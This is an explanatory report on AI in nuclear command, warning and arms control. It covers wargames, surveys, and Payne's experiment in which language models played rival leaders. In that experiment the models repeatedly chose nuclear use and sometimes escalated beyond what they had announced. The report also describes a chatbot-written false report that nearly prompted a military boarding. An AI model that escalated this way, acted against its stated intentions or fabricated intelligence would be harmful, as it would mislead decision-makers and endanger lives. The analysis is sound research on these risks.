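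| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

CNN could not find out what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Nobody has published the ship's name or the exact date, and Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that public evidence cannot show whether boarding the ship would have led to a fight. Three Democratic senators have asked for an investigation, but their letter relies on press reports and adds no confirmation, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. War on the Rocks nevertheless repeats as fact that the report nearly started a war.

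A false AI-written report therefore likely set off a military operation, but the claim about war is one person's opinion. The case did not involve nuclear warning systems, but it shows how a mistake can gain authority as it moves up the chain of command. People had time to catch this one because a ship is slow. With a missile 15 minutes away, officers could not have gone back to the analyst's sources. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules says how to verify AI-generated information before an operation.

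### Why fear of a faster rival uses up the minutes

Suppose the US president has 2 minutes to decide how to respond to a missile that arrives in 15, because his staff need the other 13 for their work. AI cuts that work to 9 minutes, so he has 6. His rival fears that this makes the United States more ready to launch, and moves its submarines closer. Its missiles now arrive in 11 minutes, which leaves the president with 2 again. He also can no longer switch the AI off, because his staff would need 13 minutes without it and the missiles would land first.

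Believing that a rival is faster can be enough to push a state toward automation. Chinese researchers who believe that AI could cut the American decision time to 90 seconds have a reason to recommend automating China's own warning system, even if the figure is wrong. Chinese automation would then worry American planners. People on both sides may favor automation without wanting a machine in charge, simply because they think a human check takes more time than their country can spare.

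A leader with a secure second-strike force is under less pressure. He does not have to match other states' speed and can use AI to check a warning more thoroughly. A leader with vulnerable silos is more likely to use the minutes AI saves to launch sooner.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in the 1980s, was an unusual attempt to solve this problem. Former Soviet officers say that leaders would have switched it on in a crisis. If it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and lost contact with the high command, officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets. These would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to any surviving missiles. Planners also considered a fully automatic version, but by most accounts the Soviet Union never adopted it. Outsiders do not know how Russia runs the system today.

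Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who was sure his country would retaliate even if he died could wait when an alarm looked doubtful. However, Moscow kept the system secret, so it did little to deter the United States. Such a system is also exposed to hackers, because an attacker who cut the high command's communications would meet one of the conditions for launch. Its sensors would still have to register nuclear explosions, and the officers in the bunker would still have to go ahead with the launch. If a state removed the officers to save time, only the sensors would remain to prevent a mistaken launch.

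### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These regular, independent reviews examine whether nuclear weapons and related systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Williams thinks AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, for example that systems behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She adds that the people who build the most capable AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officers do not understand the AI.

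A useful review would cover information flows as well as weapons. Reviewers could trace how an AI-written assessment might reach the warning centre and check whether officers there could tell that AI had written it. They could also check whether officers can still see each sensor's data separately, and whether staff can finish their work in time with the AI switched off.

A government can carry out a review alone, without trusting a rival or revealing anything to it, so reviews are easier to start than a treaty. But because reviews are secret, a good one in Washington does little to reassure Beijing. Reviews may also go out of date quickly. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule for new commercial models, a review every few years would often describe software no longer in use.

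### How to find out

Governments could run warning crews through simulated alerts, some with AI and some without. The alerts should include simulated attacks, copies of past false alarms such as Petrov's, and new kinds of false alarm that neither the crews nor the software had seen. The main measures would be how many minutes the leader had left and how many false alarms reached him. AI would pass the test if it left more time without letting more false alarms through. Half of the exercises should be set in an imagined crisis, because crews that doubt alerts in peacetime may not stay sceptical when they expect an attack.

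Changes in how states plan to launch would be the best evidence of how leaders will use any time AI saves, which exercises cannot show. If the United States and Russia took some missiles off high alert as their warning improved, leaders would be keeping the extra time for deciding. If China completed its warning system and then planned to launch within a few minutes of an alarm, AI would be helping it act faster. Satellites can detect some of the preparations, but the plans that set how long a leader has to decide are secret.

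Counts of false alarms would be easier to publish. Hart and Goldwater published them in 1980 without revealing how the sensors worked. A similar report today could give separate figures for alarms that AI raised, alarms that it dismissed and mistakes that people caught afterwards. Those figures would show whether the software was reducing errors and whether anyone was still checking it.

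## What people and language models do in simulated crises

Nobody has yet observed a nuclear crisis between two powers that both rely on AI, so researchers study simulated ones. They run wargames with human players, ask people in surveys how they would respond to an attack, and have language models play rival leaders. These methods let researchers change one thing at a time, which is impossible in a real crisis. But nobody taking part expects to die, and the fear of dying may matter a great deal in a real crisis.

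### A way into the enemy's command network

Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran the wargame in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* with 580 players in places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Thailand. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and 56 per cent had at least 15 years of professional experience. The players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

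The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. They told some teams that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Some teams were in both positions and some in neither.

| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Has the cyber weapon | 41% | 21% |
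| Has it and is vulnerable to one | 38% | 11% |
| Is vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 per cent did in the second. A typical group had fewer than 30 teams, so 21 per cent is about six teams and 11 per cent about three, and the difference between those two groups could be chance. The difference between teams with and without the cyber weapon is probably not chance. All nine or so teams that used nuclear weapons had the cyber weapon, and the probability of this would be about one in 500 if the cyber weapon had no effect.

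Players trusted the cyber weapon more than their instructions justified. Both sets of instructions used the same uncertain language, but players discounted the threat to their own side and relied heavily on their own weapon. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of teams that had only the weapon used it, as did 92 per cent of those that were also vulnerable. Just over 30 per cent of teams without the weapon still planned such an attack. Many players called it a "less escalatory option" because it was covert. But of the 43 teams that planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, 19 combined hacking with other means, such as air strikes.

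These results support Gartzke and Lindsay's warning that secretly breaking into a rival's network may make a state too bold. They give less support to the common fear that a state would fire early because it expected to lose control of its missiles. Among players whose teams were only vulnerable, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more cautious about nuclear use, in some cases because they doubted that their weapons would work.

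Other vulnerable teams reacted more dangerously. They let lower-ranking commanders launch without orders, or planned to automate the launch. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even for a successful cyber attack on the command network, and planned to tell the neighbour about this order.

The game had no live opponent, so it could not show how a hacked enemy would respond. The researchers also made the cyber weapon unrealistically strong so that a finding of no effect would be convincing. They did find an effect, and it is hard to know how far it applies to weaker weapons. They say that a weapon this effective is unlikely unless the target runs its nuclear command through a few central hubs with little backup. Schneider (2026) has since argued that such hubs can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled networks make accidental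 use more likely. A state could therefore make itself a less tempting target by spreading its command system across more sites and links.

### Fast machines and a rival's AI

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) used a wargame to explore how AI and autonomous weapons might change a conventional conflict. Players signaled resolve by changing how much freedom they gave their machines. The machines' speed led to unintended escalation. The study also suggests that crewed weapons may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

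One exploratory game can show that fast machines might cause escalation, but not how often they would, and this one did not cover nuclear warning. Still, it identifies a problem that a government could overlook. If officials give their weapons more autonomy as a warning to the other side, they also lose some of the time they would need to back down.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test of how people react to a rival's AI. In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis games with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. It randomly varied what they knew about how far a rival great power had built AI into its security services. These differences in knowledge had no observable effect on the players' strategy.

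This is evidence against the idea that leaders will rush just because they think a rival has better AI. But the players only read about the rival's AI, while Chinese planners worry specifically that an enemy could track and destroy their missiles. Horowitz argues that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike forces, because states that trust theirs are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. A better test would vary both the rival's AI and the chance that the players' missiles would survive an attack.

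### What surveys can isolate

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran a survey experiment to find out whether Americans react differently to cyber attacks and physical ones. They gave randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of the same story and compared their answers. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), they report that people were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyber attack than for a physical one, even when they thought the damage was comparable.

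The wargame players who considered hacking "less escalatory" seem to have had a similar intuition. A public that tolerates cyber attacks gives its leaders room to avoid a war, but a cabinet that expects its enemy to be equally tolerant may attack a nuclear command network and badly misjudge the response. The survey measured what citizens thought their government should do, and officials with secret information and treaty obligations might decide differently.

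In *Out of the Loop Again*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) surveyed British members of parliament and members of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia backed by nuclear threats. They found that threats tied to an automated launch system could be more credible than other threats and make people more willing to back down. The logic is that a leader who has given up control cannot lose his nerve. Some of the vulnerable wargame teams came up with the same idea unprompted. This agreement is worrying because it suggests that automating a launch might look useful to leaders as well as dangerous.

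Neither study shows that the tactic would work in a real crisis. Survey respondents can take it as given that the launch system is automated, but a real government would have to convince a suspicious rival that it was. If the government succeeded, a false alarm could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested when people trust AI advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a person. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz therefore thinks automation bias could decline as armed forces gain experience with AI, though that may depend on whether they see the AI fail. The respondents were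 ordinary adults, and identifying an aircraft in a survey is much less stressful than judging a missile warning.

### Three models and 21 nuclear crises

The best-known recent experiment, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), used only language models as players. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

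On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time. The table's two columns on wins exclude each model's game against itself.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Reached "limited nuclear use" or higher | All-out nuclear war |
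|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when games had a deadline. It reached limited nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Rivals that had seen it hold back sometimes dismissed its nuclear warnings and then lost when it escalated just before a deadline. Claude was more consistent and never chose all-out war. It usually did what it had announced at low levels of escalation, but often went further than announced at higher levels.

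The models made 285 explicit conditional nuclear threats, and the opponent backed down on the next turn after only 27 per cent of them. The survey by Schwartz and Horowitz, which seems to conflict with this result, asked people about threats backed by automatic launch, whereas the models' threats left the final choice open.

### What the 95 per cent means

Press reports concentrated on Payne's finding that 95 per cent of the games involved nuclear use. This figure refers to tactical nuclear weapons, which were used in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself. Both sides also made nuclear signals, such as putting weapons on alert, in 95 per cent of the games. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives this second figure as the share of games in which at least one side made such signals, but that was true of all the games.

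The figure for nuclear use may also be too high. Payne counts every action at or above "limited nuclear use" on his scale, but two of the higher options are only threats or preparations to attack cities. He records three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If each was made in a separate game and no nuclear weapon was used later in those games, the correct figure would be 17 of 21, or 81 per cent.

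Accidents also raised the count. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into a more extreme one. In one game GPT-5.2 ordered tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into all-out war. GPT-5.2 had also chosen a less extreme action in the other game where it ended up in all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

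The 95 per cent is not directly comparable with the 9 per cent of human teams that used nuclear weapons, because each human team made only one plan in the second scenario, while the two sides in an average game between models made about 31 choices in total. If each choice had an independent 9 per cent chance of nuclear use, 95 per cent of games would include it at least once. The match is a coincidence, and real choices would not be independent, since a team that refuses once will probably refuse again. But a rate per game is a poor measure of how often a player chooses to use nuclear weapons. Leaving out each game's last turn, the models made about 616 choices, and 28 of them, or less than 5 per cent, were at or above limited nuclear use.

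The reasons people and models gave differed more clearly. Wargame players wrote that they wanted to avoid nuclear war "at all cost", and one reported being removed as head of the government for pushing to use the arsenal. The models' explanations mostly presented tactical nuclear weapons as a way to gain an advantage. They treated all-out war as a separate and much more serious step, but did not treat the first use of a nuclear weapon that way, although people have avoided using one since 1945.

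### Rules that reward escalation

Payne's scoring rules favoured escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was larger. A big enough gain ended the game in victory. The outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a leader could destroy the enemy's cities and win. A person trying to win under these rules might also have escalated.

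No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most peaceful action they took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but a concession would normally have meant losing territory, and the game had no voters or allies to reward it. Rerunning the game with rules that made both sides lose heavily after any nuclear use would show how much of the result came from the scoring.

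The prompts also encouraged escalation. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the instructions included the line "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." In another, they included a warning that the country would lose its allies if it backed down. A model that follows such instructions may be obeying them, which is a different problem from preferring nuclear war.

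GPT-5.2's change under a deadline is also hard to interpret, because the deadline games had their own scenarios, including a feared first strike, a threat to overthrow the government and a race for scarce minerals. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two.

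He suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from its training. Developers commonly train models to give answers that people rate as helpful and harmless, and this may discourage escalation until defeat looks certain. Panda and Reddie instead point to the texts models learn from. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Both explanations are plausible, but outsiders cannot test them properly without access to the training data and methods.

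The lack of real stakes affects human players too, but they still have reputations to protect, moral beliefs and some idea of what a nuclear war would do to their families. They also have to justify their choices to teammates. Payne suggests that models may escalate more readily because they do not feel fear. Another possible explanation he offers is that the taboo on nuclear use is weaker than it looks, because no crisis since 1945 has tested it hard enough.

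### Older studies and new checks

Payne's results are consistent with an earlier study. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), five models ran eight imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old.

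The same year, *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne says the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues make a milder claim, quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), that the models "can be more aggressive" and that changes to the scenario affect them significantly. The models also failed to reflect differences between players, and telling a model that its team consisted of pacifists made little difference. This is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting how particular leaders would behave.

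*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* examines whether the language of the prompt affects restraint, since Payne ran all his games in English. This matters for governments that use models in Russian or Chinese, because a model's training texts differ between languages. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests newer models on proliferation and arms control as well as escalation. This range is useful because a model that escalates in a crisis with one winner might still recommend restraint where both sides can gain from it.

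### Why a model is a poor guide to the government it advises

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models produce evidence about models rather than people. They see more promise in using models to write scenarios, help players think through an enemy's likely responses, and sort notes afterwards. Their criticism is right about using these games to predict what human leaders would do. But if governments take advice from models, the models' behaviour also matters because it can influence decisions.

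The size of that influence depends on how leaders use the advice. Suppose leaders on their own would choose a nuclear strike in 2 of 100 crises, while a model would recommend one in 30 of those crises. The table assumes that the model's advice is unrelated to what the leaders would have decided without it.

| How leaders use the advice | Strikes in 100 crises |
|---|---|
| They ignore it | 2 |
| They follow it one time in ten | 4.8 |
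| They follow it half the time | 16 |
| They strike only if they and the model agree | 0.6 |

The same aggressive model could therefore make nuclear war eight times as likely or less than a third as likely. Testing the model alone gives only the figure of 30, and a wargame without AI gives only the figure of 2. Neither measures how often leaders would follow the model's advice.

Officials also choose what to ask a model. A president's staff might request arguments for waiting as well as for striking, or compare several models. But they might also pass on a model's conclusion without saying where it came from, as the analyst did with the false report about a Chinese ship. In Payne's games, the model's choice took effect at once, and no staff could seek a second opinion.

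### The experiment that would help most

The most useful experiment would put people and AI in the same crisis. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames with mixed teams of people and AI under pressure. Researchers could randomly give teams of serving or former officials no AI, a model that tends to recommend escalation, or one that tends to recommend waiting. Teams would play against each other in pairs, so that each move had consequences, and some would have much less time than others. At some point the AI would falsely report, for example, that an enemy missile unit was preparing to fire.

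Nuclear use would be a poor main measure because it is rare. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 9 to 20 per cent, researchers would need about 160 teams in each group, more than *Hacking Nuclear Stability* had in total. They could more easily measure how often teams act on the false report. About 42 teams in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 30 to 60 per cent when time is short. The same models should also play the crisis by themselves, to show how much of a model's behaviour remains when people make the final decision.

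## Can restraint be agreed and checked?

Governments could agree to avoid the particular dangers that wargames point to, such as automated launch and secret access to a rival's command network. By early December 2026 the United States and China had made several promises about keeping people in control of AI. None is legally binding or includes a way to check that the other side is keeping it, and Russia has promised less than either country.

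### What the governments have promised

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by War on the Rocks. This is a political statement, not a treaty, so it isn't legally binding. It also covers only the final decision. Either country could comply while letting AI judge whether an attack was under way, or while sending AI agents into the other's command network.

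In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and control. It is a recommendation, so even the states that voted for it are not legally bound by it.

Trump and Xi added to these promises at their Washington summit in September 2026, and each government published its own account. The Chinese account includes the broad principle that "AI must be kept under human control". Both governments announced a dialogue on the technology's "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the technology SI and reported that both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese foreign ministry uses AI in the wording quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

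The lack of a definition of an incident matters more than the name. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

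Finance officials run the dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first round in September as part of their trade talks, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. The dialogue is therefore part of an active series of meetings, but neither man commands his country's hackers or missile forces.

The governments promised another exchange by November. The Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 reported that they had settled on 27 November, but it is unclear whether the meeting took place. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by an account linked to Chinese state television, describes an agenda in which the two sides would discuss which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, and what should happen if it doesn't. Agreement on these points would let each side hold the other to the September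 announcement.

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin declared in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), gives no date for the dialogue and does not mention AI. The sentence about nuclear war dates from a 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Russia and the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

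Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Russia has therefore accepted no specific limit on military AI, although the general laws of war still apply to what its weapons do. Since New START expired, no treaty has limited its long-range nuclear forces either.

The most far-reaching promise is known only from an American official's account. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said more narrowly that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The broader version would require a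 person to take part in choosing every target, while the narrower one could let a general approve a campaign and leave the choice of targets to software.

No written statement after the talks contains either version, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, but the account does not specifically mention armed forces. Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi on the day of Bessent's interview, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or timing. Bessent's description is weak evidence of what China has accepted until Beijing confirms it.

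### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Deleting an AI model is harder to verify than destroying a missile, because a government cannot prove that it kept no copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a paperback. With missiles, satellites can spot the silos and inspectors can watch crews cut the weapons into pieces. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under such inspection as part of the INF Treaty of 1987.

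Inspectors would also struggle to tell what a model is for. In a largely AI-written part of their essay, Dodge and Hochberg point out that one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". Limiting its military use means limiting what people ask it to do.

Inspection can reveal too much as well. When American and Russian inspectors counted warheads under New START, the host country could cover them to hide their design. An inspector who examined a targeting system's software would learn what it recognises, and therefore which decoys would fool it. The owner could also replace the software soon after the inspector left.

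Governments are also unsure what they would be giving up. A general can estimate the effect of scrapping 100 missiles, but nobody knows how useful the next generation of military AI will be. War on the Rocks predicts that this uncertainty will make great powers reluctant to accept any limit on development.

### What could be checked

Large data centres are the easiest part of AI to detect, because they need a great deal of power and give off heat. Suppose a new model takes 100,000 advanced chips 100 days to train, or 10 million chip-days. A government that hid 5,000 chips in a tunnel would need 2,000 days, about five and a half years. But if better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, then two years later the same chips could train an equally good model in about 220 days. A limit based on the size of data centres would therefore have to become stricter every year.

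Chips with built-in reporting could reveal some of what happens inside a data centre. They could record how long they had run and how many other chips they were connected to, without recording the data they processed. They could also help prove their location, because no signal travels more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a coded message within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.

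This would require more trust than it first appears, because Chinese users would fear that an American chip also reported secrets or had an off switch, and Americans would fear the same of Chinese chips. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of the H200s they are allowed to buy, so American chips may cover a shrinking part of China's industry. Smuggling is another problem. Dodge and Hochberg cite a February 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over the true destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

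Governments could compare how they test new models. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Each side could run the other's tests on its own public models and publish the scores. This would work best for dangers both sides want to avoid, such as models that help terrorists make biological weapons. It would reveal little about secret military models, and a developer that had seen the test questions could train its model to pass.

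Checking compliance with rules of conduct does not require inspecting AI models. If the United States and China banned cyber attacks on each other's nuclear command, each could look for violations in its own networks. Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of discovering any one intrusion, independent of whether it discovers others. If its rival attempted ten, it would have an 89 per cent chance of discovering at least one.

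A country that found malware would still have to work out who planted it, and a third state might plant some to set the two governments against each other. The ban would also have to cover spying, because the victim often cannot tell a spy's software from a weapon. Both governments would then lose a source of warning about each other's missiles, which may be why neither has offered such a ban.

### Red lines and the meaning of human control

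In September 2026, two members of a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing published proposals for their governments. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command or most important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes red lines to stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

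These red lines, as described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, would still let a president order hackers into a rival's nuclear command network. They would permit even the intrusion that Gartzke and Lindsay consider most dangerous, one the victim never notices, as long as a person ordered it. But a narrow rule is easier to accept because neither side would have to give up its spying, and it would make an attack by an AI agent acting on its own a clear violation. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

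Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", since two countries could use the same phrase for very different levels of automation. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on Bessent's announcement, asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make.

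A definition of human control is more useful if someone can fail to meet it. An officer who has an hour to approve 600 targets has six seconds for each, and few people would call that control. Two governments could agree on a minimum time for each decision and on the information an officer must be able to see. They could also add 100 false targets to an exercise and count how many the officers rejected. If officers rejected only 10 rather than 90, they would mostly be agreeing with the machine instead of checking its work.

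Armed forces could run these exercises alone, but a rival would have to take their word for the results. Outside checks are more feasible for nuclear launch, because some safeguards are physical. If a launch requires two people to turn keys that no computer can turn, an inspector could examine the locks without seeing any software. The inspection would not show whether the people had acted on a false warning from AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise argues that agreements have to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

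### If China cheats and the West complies

Dodge and Hochberg expect an AI treaty to restrain only the United States, because US law would make companies and agencies obey it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own organisations did not have to. Their precedents are German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. They also think China favours AI arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down.

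The Soviet record also shows how much inspection matters. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. It destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the INF Treaty, with American inspectors present. Those inspections ended in 2001. American officials say Russia began testing a forbidden missile later that decade, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Dodge and Hochberg's objection is therefore stronger against limits on software that nobody can inspect than against limits on things inspectors can see.

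Some opponents of negotiation want Washington to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them. Like a treaty, this policy depends on knowing where chips go, and they admit that the present controls leak. Leaks do less damage to an embargo than to a treaty, because an embargo with gaps still slows China down, but evasion of a treaty could leave the United States as the only country obeying it. Better tracking of chips would help with both.

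One reply to the cheating objection is to choose limits that benefit each side even if the other breaks them. Suppose a measure is worth *b* to a state if its rival complies and costs it *c* if the rival cheats. The state should accept when the chance of compliance, *p*, is high enough:

p > c / (b + c)

The table uses invented values, with a benefit of 2 in every case. For the limit on AI development, the honest side loses 1 for each month of undetected cheating.

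| Measure | Cost if the rival cheats | Chance of compliance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 0.1 | 5% |
| Limit on AI development, cheating found after two months | 2 | 50% |
| Limit on AI development, cheating found after eight months | 8 | 80% |

A hotline makes sense even to someone who thinks China probably won't use it honestly. A limit on AI development requires far more trust, especially if violations would take a long time to detect. Most estimates put the American lead over China at four to eight months, so the United States could lose its whole lead if inspectors took eight months to detect a Chinese violation.

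A state also gives up little by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. If China secretly automated its launch system, the United States would be in more danger, but it would not become safer by automating its own. China would also gain no bargaining power while its system stayed secret. The United States can therefore keep this promise without being sure that China does.

According to The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

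### What hotlines can do

Another approach is to begin with confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals easier to understand without limiting their forces. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, important messages had taken hours to arrive. The hotline at first carried written messages, which gave translators time to avoid mistakes.

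During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft to help. He used the hotline to Moscow to tell Soviet leaders where the aircraft were going and why, so that they would not mistake the flight for an American attack. In 1987 Washington and Moscow added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to exchange notifications, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 President Barack Obama used the centres' link to warn Putin about interference in the American election, although a warning could not force Russia to stop.

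The new channel also cannot make the other side answer. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, explains that Chinese officers will not talk to their American counterparts until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". An AI agent could do serious damage in minutes. The channel would be useful in such a case only if both sides had duty officers with permission to send a first message at once, even if it only confirmed that they were investigating.

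The recipient would also have to believe the message, and a government that had ordered an attack might still claim it was an accident. Suppose Beijing finds an American AI agent in a power company's network and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. If Washington would always report an accident, but would also claim an accident in 80 per cent of deliberate attacks, its message should lower Beijing's estimate only to 44 per cent.

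Suppose Washington also sends the addresses the agent is using and instructions for shutting it down. An attacker would rarely do that, because it would ruin the attack. If such a message followed every accident but only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, the chance of a deliberate attack would fall to about 5 per cent. Participants in the dialogue could agree in advance on what the message should contain.

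### Rules that ships can follow

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for how the two navies' ships and aircraft should behave near each other, such as using agreed signals and not simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles. It did not limit the size of either navy. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

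Sailors could see a violation for themselves, so the agreement needed no inspectors. Governments could write similar rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft. If a drone must stay at least 500 metres from a foreign warship, observers can check its distance without examining its software, whether a person or a computer is steering it. Such rules cannot cover what AI does out of sight, for example in an intelligence centre or a computer network.

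The agreement also failed to prevent deliberate clashes. In February 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, because Moscow rejected the American claim to a right of passage there. Both governments kept the incident from escalating, but the rules had not settled the dispute over passage. Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement that grew out of the 1975 Helsinki accords.

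The United States and China have a similar process for accidents at sea and in the air. Their officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters, and another group met in Washington earlier that month to discuss crisis communications. Their armed forces are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. These officers would be the natural choice to discuss military AI, and they have more direct experience of accidents than the finance officials who lead the AI dialogue.

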